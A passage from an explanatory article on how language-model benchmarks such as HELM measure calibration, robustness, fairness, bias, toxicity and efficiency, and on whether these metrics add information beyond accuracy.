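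They also found that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guesses among four options with a stated confidence of 25%. This does not prove that all five were poorly calibrated, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The invented model whose confidence is always 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but would also score worse than 0.1875. But no perfectly calibrated model can have an expected Brier score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is strong evidence of miscalibration. Most of its answers had a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

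Refusals make such scores harder to interpret. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence. Excluding those replies would have improved the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. But most refusals were on questions about books, and most of those were over copyright, which has little to do with how well a model can assess its own limits.

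Newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six labs and found that they routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence in that range for almost all its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more.

### Does asking more than once help?

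Testers can usually get a better signal of a model's uncertainty by running it several times. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need no log probabilities, using four models and 500 questions from each dataset. For three datasets with free-text answers, another model, GPT-5.1, judged which answers were right.

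When Wang and Zhang had the models reason, answer and state their confidence once, the average ECE was 0.235 and the average AUROC was 0.72. They then asked five times, grouped answers with the same meaning and combined the stated confidences. This lowered the average ECE to 0.121 and raised the average AUROC to 0.81. Methods based only on agreement among repeated answers had average AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.78. Agreement and stated confidence therefore seem to provide partly different information.

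Wang and Zhang also improved calibration with a single request for several candidate answers, with confidences that had to add up to 100% and an option for "none of the above". This gave an average ECE of 0.141, close to the result of asking the simpler question five times. The model presumably has to lower its confidence in its top answer when it names alternatives.

Repeated sampling can worsen calibration when a model is nearly always right. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering dataset, GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of questions correctly, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.010 with one request to 0.108 with five. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent answers lowered its combined confidence too much.

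Findings on hedging words conflict. Tao and colleagues found that hedging words gave better calibration and better ordering than either token probabilities or a stated number. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, hedging words were the weakest of the four methods that rely on the model's own statements, with an average ECE of 0.254 for a single request. The difference may come from how each team turned words into numbers. Tao and colleagues had another language model judge how uncertain each answer sounded, whereas Wang and Zhang used a fixed list of expressions and values. The studies also used different question formats, multiple choice in one and free text in the other.

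In Tao and colleagues' study, small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge tended to rate such replies as uncertain. Many of these replies were also wrong, so the small models seemed better at flagging their errors than they were. The team had checked the judge only in a small experiment.

None of these substitutes measures exactly what HELM's calibration column does. A stated percentage may reflect a way of speaking that the model learned in training, and agreement between samples shows how stable an answer is, not whether it is right. Calibration scores from 2022 and 2026 are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same signal, the same kind of error and the same bins.

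### Robustness to harmless changes

HELM's robustness score is a worst-case accuracy. The tester alters each item in ways that should not affect the answer, runs the model on every version and keeps the lowest score for that item:

$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\, m\big(\text{model}(T_j(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $T_j(x_i)$ is version $j$ of item $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $m$ is the scenario's usual accuracy measure. For the core scenarios, Liang and colleagues combine four changes. They put the text in lower case, replace phrases such as "it is" with contractions, and turn each space into one to three spaces. They also try to misspell each word with a probability of 10%, but the actual rate is lower because many words are not on the Wikipedia list of common misspellings they use. "What is the capital of France?" might become "what's teh capital of france?",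 with some wider gaps between the words. Because they apply all four changes together, a drop in the score can't be traced to any one of them.

The original item always counts as one of the versions. Here are four invented items with one altered version each:

| Item | Original | Altered | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0 |
| 3 | wrong | right | 0 |
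| 4 | wrong | wrong | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The model gets half of the original items and half of the altered items right, but only a quarter of the items right in both versions. Robustness cannot be higher than accuracy, because the lowest score for an item cannot be higher than the score for the original. A low robustness score may just mean that the model is bad at the task, so the difference between the two scores is more informative. In the anatomy example, accuracy was 0.571 and robustness was 0.551, so on 2% of the questions the model answered the original correctly but got an altered version wrong.

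Including the original input also prevents a problem seen in Dynaboard's ranking, where a program that gave every review the same label got a perfect robustness score. Under HELM's rule, the program's robustness would equal its accuracy.

Worst-case scores depend on how many versions of each item the tester tries. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each version right, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of getting all of five versions right. Two benchmarks that try different numbers of versions can therefore give the same model very different robustness scores.

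### Contrast sets, and what robustness scores leave out

A model's answers can stay the same after harmless changes to a text either because it interprets the text correctly or because it makes little use of it. Contrast sets help distinguish these cases by making small changes that should alter the answer. For example, changing "I would gladly watch it again" to "I would never watch it again" turns a positive film review into a negative one. A program that always answers "positive" would get only one version of each pair right, so its worst-case score would be zero, even though typos would never change its answer.

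Changes to an input that alter the correct answer are hard to automate, because someone has to work out the new answer. For BoolQ and IMDB, the only core scenarios with this test, HELM uses contrast sets that the creators of the original datasets wrote. Liang and colleagues excluded the BoolQ changes that leave the answer the same.

Both tests make small changes to existing items, so they measure what Liang and colleagues call local robustness. They do not vary the format of the prompt around the item, which can also change a model's answers. They also do not cover distribution shift, where the texts a model is used on differ from its training data. A model might handle typos in news articles well and still do badly on hospital notes. To test for this, HELM's designers would have needed scenarios labelled by domain or group, and information about each model's training data, which developers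 often withheld.

HELM's robustness score also leaves out deliberate attacks, in which someone studies a model's replies and keeps changing the wording until something works. Imitating this means sending each model many requests and adapting them to its answers, which was too expensive across 30 models. The "worst case" in the score is only the worst of a few versions that the testers prepared without looking for the model's weak points. A high score is evidence that a model can cope with careless typing, but not that it can withstand a deliberate attack.

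## How are fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency measured?

HELM's main fairness measure, like its robustness score, is the model's worst-case accuracy across altered versions of each input. For fairness, the alterations change who seems to be speaking or who the text is about. Liang and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness. When a dataset labels the groups involved, they also compare the model's accuracy across groups.

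### Changing the dialect, names or gender

| What changes | How | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Standard American English words become African American English ones | The grammar stays the same |
| Gender | "Grandfather" becomes "grandmother", or a pronoun changes | The software does not track which words refer to the same person |
| First name | A name common in one racial or gender group becomes one common in another | Links between names and groups change over time |
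| Last name | A surname common in one racial group becomes one common in another | Many people change their surname when they marry |

The tester also changes any of these words in the reference answer, so that a correct "she" does not count as an error.

Liang and colleagues admit that swapping words is a poor imitation of African American English. They make every swap they can and expect this to exaggerate any gap between groups, which they prefer to missing one. But word swaps could also hide a gap, because a model might handle a few unfamiliar words in standard sentences well and still misread the dialect's grammar.

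In the anatomy example, the fairness score was 4.7 percentage points below accuracy. A gap like this does not show which group is worse off, or whether any group is. Here are two invented models that answer 100 questions about men, and then the same questions about women:

| | Right about men | Right about women | Right about both | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 72 | 72 | 0.72 |
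| Model B | 76 | 76 | 72 | 0.72 |

Model A does worse when the question is about a woman. Model B is equally accurate for both, but its answers are unstable. It gets four questions right only in the male version and four others only in the female version. HELM also computes accuracy on the altered items alone, and the two models score differently on that measure.

A more basic limitation is that all the altered items start from text by or about one group. If a set of medical questions comes mostly from men, changing "he" to "she" would not add questions about pregnancy, so a model that knows little about pregnancy could still get a high fairness score.

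### Comparing accuracy between groups

Comparing accuracy on real text from or about each group avoids this problem. Liang and colleagues compute accuracy for each group and compare the figures by hand. They did not choose among the many proposed formulas for combining such figures into one fairness score, because the right choice depends on how people will use the model.

This method needs group labels, which most datasets lack, and the available labels can be patchy or uncertain. In HELM's samples of English from around the world, only the collections from Canada, Hong Kong, India and the United States have usable gender labels. The labels on its African American and white tweets are estimates, which the dataset's creators inferred from each tweet's words and the demographics of the neighbourhood where it was posted. They kept tweets whose labels had an estimated probability above 80%.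 Because the wording helped to decide the label, the sample probably contains too many tweets in a distinctive style and too few from African Americans who write in standard English.

A gap in accuracy between groups may also have a cause other than the group. If comments that mention religion are more often sarcastic than comments that mention gender, a model will probably misjudge more of the religion comments. Word swaps can help identify the cause because they keep the rest of the item fixed. If a model is less accurate on real comments about women, but swapping the gender words doesn't affect it, the topics of those comments are probably causing the errors.

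### Bias in what a model writes

Liang and colleagues use "fairness" to refer to how accurate a model is for different groups, and "bias" to refer to properties of the text it produces. They define social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", so a model could answer every question correctly and still be biased if it wrote about men far more often than women.

HELM measures two such asymmetries by counting words. Demographic representation is how evenly the model mentions different groups. Stereotypical association is how evenly it mentions them alongside a particular word, such as the name of a profession. In HELM's worked example, a model writes four sentences. Two are about a male mathematician and together contain "his" twice and "he" once. A third mentions a mathematician and "her" lecture. The fourth is about a father, a son and a daughter playing soccer. In total, the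 sentences contain five male words and two female ones.

The score is the distance between the observed shares and a reference:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|P_{\text{obs}}(i)-P_{\text{ref}}(i)\right|$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $P_{\text{obs}}(i)$ is group $i$'s share of the words counted and $P_{\text{ref}}(i)$ is the share it would have in unbiased text. HELM uses an even split as the reference, so each gender's reference share is 0.5. The observed shares are 5/7 and 2/7, so the representation score is ½ × (|5/7 − 0.5| + |2/7 − 0.5|) = 0.214.

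The association score for "mathematician" uses only the three sentences that contain that word. They have three male words and one female word, so the score is ½ × (|3/4 − 0.5| + |1/4 − 0.5|) = 0.25. HELM repeats this for a long list of terms and averages the results. A score of 0 means an even split. The maximum is 0.5 for two genders but 0.67 for three racial groups, so the gender and race scores are not on the same scale.

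The representation and association scores can be very different. If a model described every mathematician as male and every nurse as female, in equal numbers, its representation score would be 0 and its association score would be 0.5, the worst possible. The association score can also be high without any stereotype about particular jobs. A model that used male words 75% of the time for every profession would score 0.25.

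The even split is a value judgment, and Liang and colleagues' formula allows other references, such as the actual share of men and women in each profession. With a reference of 75% men, the model in the example would have an association score of 0 for "mathematician", and a model that mentioned both genders equally would score 0.25. This reference would suit someone who wants text to mirror society, but it would count reproducing an existing imbalance as unbiased. But an even split makes little sense for some tasks, such as summarizing an article about a men's football match, where a good summary should contain mostly male words.

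Small samples make a model look more biased than it is. Suppose a model is equally likely to use a male or a female word, and each choice is independent. With only four such words, its bias score would average 0.19, because an imbalance in either direction counts as bias. The 0.25 in the worked example is therefore little evidence of bias. With thousands of words, this problem nearly disappears for overall representation, but it may remain for rarely mentioned professions.

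HELM's word lists also have problems. HELM identifies race by surname, with lists for white, Hispanic and Asian people but none for Black people. The white list includes "martin", so a mention of Martin Luther King would count as white if the software ignores capital letters, which seems likely because the lists are in lower case. The female list has "femen" where the male list has "males", apparently a misprint, so HELM does not count the word "females".

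The count also includes gendered words that describe people other than the one in the profession. "The mathematician thanked his mother and sisters" has one male word and two female ones, so the count would link mathematicians with women. Liang and colleagues point out another problem, which linguists call marking. People tend to state a gender when it is unexpected. A writer who assumes that nurses are women may write "nurse" for a woman and "male nurse" for a man, and the count would then associate nursing with men. HELM Classic's targeted scenarios include a different kind of test, BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A later safety benchmark also uses BBQ.

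### Toxicity and the Perspective API

HELM's toxicity score is the share of a model's outputs that the Perspective API rates as toxic. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched this free online service in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It scores short texts from 0 to 1, and HELM counts 0.5 or above as toxic. In Liang and colleagues' illustration, one of three outputs counts as toxic, for a score of 1/3. That output describes a man as the son of an immigrant grocer. Most readers would find that harmless, so the example also illustrates a false alarm, whether or not the team intended it to.

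False positives distort toxicity scores most when toxic outputs are rare. Suppose 1% of a model's 10,000 outputs are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 toxic outputs and 495 harmless ones, giving a toxicity score of 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. Differences between models' scores could then come mostly from how often their harmless text is wrongly flagged.

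Newer toxicity classifiers did better on leaderboards in 2022, but Liang and colleagues chose Perspective because researchers had tested it extensively and knew its weaknesses. They also published all the model outputs so that others could score them with a different tool.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that it was never fit for such a central role. One complaint is that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the people who labelled the training data could apply the label if only one of these was true. The definition also fits online comments better than summaries or exam answers, which are not part of a discussion anyone could leave.

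The service also reads only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would miss abuse at the end of a long answer. It scores text without context, and researchers have found that it too often flags African American English and reclaimed slurs, while missing hatred that depends on background knowledge. A model that writes more African American English could therefore get a worse toxicity score without being any more abusive. In one test, the service gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

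Some developers have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. Hartmann and colleagues argue that if developers then use Perspective to test the finished model, the test cannot detect the filter's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic and the filter removes it, the model will rarely write in that dialect, so it will score well.

This is a strong argument against treating the toxicity score as a neutral measure of harm, but a weaker one against HELM's choice of Perspective in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. Liang and colleagues chose Perspective for a similar reason.

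### Can anyone still repeat the toxicity measurement?

Within months of HELM's release, its toxicity evaluation could no longer be repeated exactly, because Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model behind Perspective without telling users and offered no way to use an old version. In April 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the text that 37 HELM models had written in response to RealToxicityPrompts (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The toxicity score changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24, so at least 11 models changed rank only because other models' scores had changed.

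The largest change was for OpenAI's text-curie-001, whose toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had similar scores, so this drop moved it from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models kept roughly the same positions. The changes therefore cast more doubt on small differences in rank than on the broad contrast between the best and worst models.

Older scores had changed much more. In RealToxicityPrompts, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic under the scores published in 2020, but only 11,676 did when rescored in February 2023. Anyone who compared a new model's score with an old published one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for progress. Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that HELM keep a fixed set of texts, score it again whenever a new model was added, and rescore every model if the scores for those texts had changed.

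That remedy will soon be unavailable. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. As of early December 2026, people who already have access can still score text, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests after February. The documentation for Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* software still lists toxicity among its metrics, but any part that relies on Perspective will stop working in January. Researchers will still be able to read the old scores and the outputs behind them, but they will not be able to check those scores or add a new model to the same column.

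Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A researcher could run a new classifier on the same texts and see where the two disagree, which would give some idea of how their scores relate. The comparison would not show how Perspective would have scored text from a future model.

The possible replacements have different weaknesses. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits its definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service can change without notice, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open models that classify text according to a written policy, so their results depend on who writes the policy. Hartmann and colleagues say that none of these tools offers both a clearly defined measure and reproducible results.

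For the open models, reproducibility seems easier to fix than accuracy. A tester can save a copy of the model and publish the policy with the scores, which was never possible with Perspective. Accuracy may not be the main obstacle. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) reports that in earlier studies proprietary language models detected harmful content more accurately than the best commercial tools. But those models are also services that a company can change or withdraw.

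### Training energy and response time

HELM's efficiency column covers both the training of a model and its use. For training, Liang and colleagues report energy use and carbon dioxide emissions. They use the developer's own figures if there are any, and otherwise estimate them:

$$\text{energy} = n_{\text{GPU}} \times W_{\text{GPU}} \times t_{\text{train}} \times \text{PUE}$$

$$\text{emissions} = \text{energy} \times c_{\text{region}}$$

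Here $n_{\text{GPU}}$ is the number of chips, $W_{\text{GPU}}$ is the power each one draws in kilowatts, and $t_{\text{train}}$ is the training time in hours. PUE (power usage effectiveness) accounts for cooling and other overheads, and the team sets it to 1.1. $c_{\text{region}}$ is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity where the training took place.

Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 chips for 33 days, or 792 hours. At 0.4 kilowatts per chip, this comes to 992 × 0.4 × 792 × 1.1, or about 345,700 kilowatt-hours. Three models of almost the same size had very different totals:

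| Model | Energy (megawatt-hours) | Grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour | Tonnes of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 345.7 | 367.8 | 127.2 |
| BLOOM | 474.4 | 64 | 30.4 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 1,287.1 | 429 | 552.2 |

BLOOM used more energy than OPT-175B but caused less than a quarter of the emissions, because its developers trained it in France, where electricity is low in carbon. GPT-3's energy figure assumes an older, less efficient type of chip. These estimates are rough because they assume a fixed power draw for each chip and leave out other processors and the manufacture of the hardware. For some models, including those from AI21 Labs, the team lacked enough information to make an estimate.

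HELM measures efficiency in use with two adjusted response times, because raw response times depend not only on the model but also on the provider's hardware and software and on how many other people are using the service. The denoised runtime keeps the effect of the provider's hardware and software but removes delays caused by other traffic. The idealized runtime estimates how long the model would take on a standard setup of Nvidia A100 chips and Megatron software.

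Both treat a request as having two parts:

$$\text{total time} = F(\text{prompt tokens}) + g \times \text{output tokens}$$

$F$ is the time the model takes to process a prompt of a given length, and $g$ is the time it takes to write each output token. If a prompt takes 0.2 seconds and each output token takes 0.03 seconds, a 100-token answer takes 3.2 seconds and a 200-token answer takes 6.2 seconds. The length of the answer can therefore affect the total time more than the length of the prompt.

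The denoised runtime is more useful to a customer, who has to use the service as it is, while the idealized runtime is better for comparing the models themselves. Narayanan et al., in *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*, compared ten models from 2022 and found that the speed of some services often came from the provider's optimisations and had little to do with the model. However, testers cannot compute the idealized runtime for models whose developers keep the design secret.

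### Cost per task and the Pareto frontier

Current leaderboards often report what a task costs the user. The cost depends on the number of tokens as well as the price of each one:

$$\text{cost per task} = \text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price}$$

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task, because many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. For a model priced at $2 per million output tokens that writes 40,000 tokens per task, the output costs $0.08. For one priced at $10 per million that writes 4,000 tokens, the output costs $0.04.

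Arena (2026), a website that rates models by users' votes on their answers, lists the median cost per task beside each rating. These four Google models appeared on its leaderboard for hard prompts on 22 November 2026:

| Model | Rating | Median cost per task | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,547 | $0.09 | yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,545 | $0.04 | yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,541 | $0.08 | no |
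| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,518 | $0.01 | yes |

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Neon is not on it, because Argon has a higher rating and costs half as much, so someone who cares only about rating and cost has no reason to choose Neon. The other three are on the frontier. Carbon has the highest rating, Flash is the cheapest, and Argon is cheaper than Carbon and rated higher than Flash.

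The frontier alone does not determine which of the three to choose. Argon costs four times as much as Flash for 27 more points, and Carbon costs more than twice as much as Argon for another 2. Ratings of this kind usually follow the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 27-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons and a 2-point lead means 50.3%. Carbon would also drop off the frontier if its rating fell by three points.

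Missing data can affect the frontier too. Arena had 427 models on this leaderboard but left 315 off the cost chart because it had no cost data for them. The highest-ranked of these was in 28th place, so the top of the frontier is unaffected, but some of the missing models might belong at the cheap end. Rounding also makes that end hard to read. Nine of the 11 models on the frontier are listed at $0.01, although the lower-rated ones must be slightly cheaper to be there.

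The frontier also changes with the task. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard from the same day, Argon had the highest rating, 1,537, and Carbon was not on the frontier. Claude Fable 5.1 was 7 points behind Argon and cost $0.46 per task, more than 11 times as much. But every model in the top 15 of both leaderboards has the same listed cost on each, so Arena apparently uses one cost per model for all kinds of prompt. If a model writes much longer reasoning for mathematics than for other questions, the mathematics chart understates its cost.

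Cost per task is easy to understand and works for closed models, but it mixes the model's efficiency with the provider's pricing. A company can cut its price to win customers, which would move a model onto the frontier without changing the computation or energy it needs.

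## Do the extra metrics show anything that accuracy does not?

HELM Classic measured several qualities on the same tasks, so its designers could check whether a model's accuracy predicts its other scores. If it does, the extra metrics cost money and add little information. The evidence came from 4,939 runs of 30 models on 42 scenarios. These runs required about 17.4 million queries, $38,001 for commercial services and about 19,500 hours of chip time for the open models.

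### What HELM Classic found in 2022

For each core scenario, Liang and colleagues computed the correlation between each pair of metrics across the models. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Metric | How it related to accuracy across models |
|---|---|
| Robustness and fairness | Very strongly, in all scenarios |
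| Calibration | Differently from one scenario to the next |
| Gender bias in the model's own text | More accurate models were somewhat more biased |
| Toxicity | Hardly at all, because almost all the scores were close to zero |
| Response time | Weakly |

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first overall for accuracy, robustness and fairness, and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was in the top three on all three measures. The robustness result agreed with earlier research, but the fairness result surprised Liang and colleagues because several earlier studies had found that fairer models were less accurate. They think accuracy correlates strongly with robustness and fairness partly because of how they chose to measure those two qualities.

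There were some large exceptions. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on NarrativeQA, the questions about books and film scripts. Its accuracy was 72.6% on the original questions but only 38.9% when the score also counted versions with typos and other harmless changes.

Meta's OPT-175B had a similar problem on CivilComments, where the task is to say whether a comment is toxic. It correctly classified 51.3% of comments that mention Black people and 50.8% of those that mention White people, which is no better than guessing. Its robustness scores for the two groups were 8.8% and 24.3%. A model that guessed independently on an original comment and one altered version would get both right 25% of the time, so the 24.3% may show only that OPT-175B was guessing. But accuracy alone did not reveal the difference in robustness between the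 two groups.

The team found another gap when it measured how well models predict tweets. It used bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. OPT-175B did best on this test, but it averaged 1.506 bits per byte on tweets by white users and 2.114 on tweets in African American English, which is 40% more. Some of the gap could come from the tweets themselves, since two collections of text are rarely equally predictable. But Liang and colleagues generally found such gaps in every model when they had data on demographic groups.

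More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA (correlation above 0.8) but had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag, a similar test of common sense (correlation above 0.85). Nobody could have inferred a model's calibration from its accuracy without knowing which pattern applied. Liang and colleagues say the relationship also depends on how the tester turns the questions into prompts.

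The result for BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, is more worrying. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous: the text doesn't contain enough information to answer them, and the model should say so. The three most accurate models, text-davinci-002 (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%), were also the only ones whose bias on the ambiguous questions matched common social prejudices. All the others were biased in the opposite direction. Their accuracy was below 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so they may have understood the questions too poorly to apply a stereotype. Even so, someone who chose a model by its BBQ accuracy would have picked one with the more harmful kind of bias.

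Models seldom reproduced long passages of copyrighted text, but the most accurate ones did so most often. Models also ranked differently on bias than on toxicity. In comparisons with all the other models, T0++ was the most toxic but among the three least biased on gender. OpenAI's older davinci model was among the four most biased but one of the less toxic.

### What HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities left out

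Stanford CRFM released HELM Lite in December 2023, a year after HELM Classic, because the original had become too heavy to run. It dropped several parts for different reasons:

| What HELM Lite dropped | Reason |
|---|---|
| Robustness and fairness | They correlated well with accuracy in HELM Classic |
| Calibration | Many newer interfaces hid the models' probabilities |
| Prediction of running text | Same reason, and long documents were awkward to process |
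| Information retrieval | Very expensive to run |

HELM Lite covers only capabilities and leaves safety to a separate benchmark. It dropped only robustness and fairness because they seemed redundant, with the caveat that their correlation with accuracy held for "at least the simple ones" defined in HELM Classic.

The savings made room for new subjects. HELM Lite has ten scenarios:

- **Reading and general knowledge:** NarrativeQA, and two versions of NaturalQuestions (Google searches), one with the relevant passage and one without
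- **Exams:** OpenBookQA (elementary science), five of MMLU's 57 subjects, and MedQA (US medical licensing questions)
- **Mathematics:** GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems)
- **Other skills:** five of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, which tests legal interpretation, and translation into English from five languages in WMT14

Each scenario has one main score, which can depend on more than the model's knowledge. HELM Lite is strict about format, so a correct answer in a chatty sentence can count as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo finished below the older GPT-4 because, according to Stanford CRFM, it did not follow the instructions as well. This strictness makes sense if another program has to read the answer, but the score alone doesn't show whether a model lacked knowledge or ignored the format.

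Later leaderboards in the series also gave each row one main score. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) does this for seven Arabic tests. HELM Capabilities, which Stanford CRFM released in March 2025, compared 22 models on five skills. The team picked one test for each skill, looking for recent, well-made tests on which the best models did not already have near-perfect scores:

| Row | What it measures | Items | What decides the score |
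|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 1,000 | Answer key |
| GPQA | Graduate-level reasoning | 448 | Answer key |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas | 541 | A script |
| WildBench | Conversation | 1,000 | Three model judges with a checklist |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad-level mathematics | 1,000 | Three model judges with the correct answer |

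Following instructions now has its own row, which makes a failure to follow them easier to see than in HELM Lite. The best model also varied by row, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Palmyra-X-004 on IFEval and DeepSeek v3 on WildBench. However, more rows can't replace the missing metric columns, because none of the five tests checks whether a model's answer changes when a question is reworded.

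### Does a strong correlation make a column redundant?

The main problem with the argument for dropping robustness is that HELM's robustness score contains accuracy. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers the original and the altered versions correctly. For items that are simply right or wrong, this means:

$$\text{robustness} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{share of right answers that survive the changes}$$

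If accuracy varies a lot between models and the surviving share varies less, robustness will follow accuracy even if the surviving share has nothing to do with it. Here are six invented models:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of right answers that survive | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.380 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.510 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
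| F | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.640 |

The correlation between accuracy and the surviving share is exactly zero, so accuracy does not predict how well a model copes with typos. But the correlation between accuracy and robustness is 0.97. The same applies to HELM's main fairness score, which is also a worst-case accuracy.

A second problem is that most of the correlation comes from the difference between weak and strong models, which matters little to someone choosing between the two best models in the table. Model F is the most accurate, but Model E is the most robust. The models in HELM Classic covered a very wide range. In comparisons of accuracy across the core scenarios, text-davinci-002 beat other models more than 90% of the time, while YaLM, from the Russian company Yandex, won less than 25% of the time. The order was less stable among models that were closer together. OPT-175B ranked above GLM-130B,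 from Tsinghua University, for accuracy, but the two roughly swapped places for robustness.

A single large drop also has little effect on a correlation across 30 models. Suppose that 29 models have accuracies spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.75 and each keeps 90% of its accuracy after perturbation, while the thirtieth falls from 0.726 to 0.389, as TNLG v2 did. The correlation between accuracy before and after perturbation is still 0.96. A designer who looked only at this correlation would drop the column, and a user who picked TNLG v2 would discover its weakness to typos only after people started using it.

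Finally, correlation shows whether two metrics rank the models similarly, but users often need to know the scores themselves. If typos cut every model's accuracy by half, accuracy and robustness would correlate perfectly. The robustness column would add nothing to the ranking, but it would be very useful to a hospital deciding whether any of the models is good enough.

HELM Lite's designers may still have made a reasonable decision. Perturbations multiply the number of queries, and a benchmark that aims mainly to rank models may gain more from adding a subject such as law. But the 2022 correlations are weak evidence that robustness adds no information. A better test would use current models and compare each model's accuracy with the share of that accuracy it loses under perturbation.

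### Rewording exam questions

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on original and reworded versions of three tests. One set of rewordings replaced words with synonyms, while the other kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.72 percentage points and new sentence structures by 1.64.

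Because the study gives scores for each model, it is possible to count how many pairs of models change places. With 23 models there are 253 pairs. After the synonym changes, the order was reversed for:

| Test | Task | Pairs reversed, out of 253 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 2 |
| SQuAD (exact match) | Finding an answer in a Wikipedia passage | 10 |
| AMEGA | Free-text answers about clinical cases | 12 |

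These counts support HELM Lite's decision, at least for ranking. About 95% or more of model pairs kept their order on all three tests, although Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are brittle. Most reversals were between models ranked close together, though one on SQuAD was between the top two, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The AMEGA reversals may be partly noise, since only nine of the 23 models had a statistically significant drop on that test.

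Some of the 7.72 points may also come from poor synonyms. In the team's example, rewording changes the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of a theory, so the new answer is harder for both people and models to recognise. A drop on items like this is weak evidence of whether a model copes with ordinary differences in wording.

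*Brittlebench* (2026) tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It reports that even the mildest changes to its prompts altered the models' ranking in roughly half of the tasks when the prompts included worked examples. This result seems more pessimistic, but it is compatible with most pairs of models staying in order, because six models form 15 pairs and reversing one pair is enough to change the ranking.

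Losses relative to a model's original accuracy are more informative because they remove most of the built-in link to accuracy. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to the wording reduced accuracy by 6.87% for GPT-5-nano and 22.30% for a Gemini model. Among smaller models, Gemma-2-2B lost 35.68%, while the even smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B lost 10.00%, which was not statistically significant. Differences this large can matter when two models start with similar accuracy.

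Making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily make it robust either. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 GSM8K problems. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original problems from 0.42 to 0.90. When the problems contained words with swapped letters, its accuracy with the same kind of prompt was 0.70, more than a fifth lower.

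### Agents with faulty information

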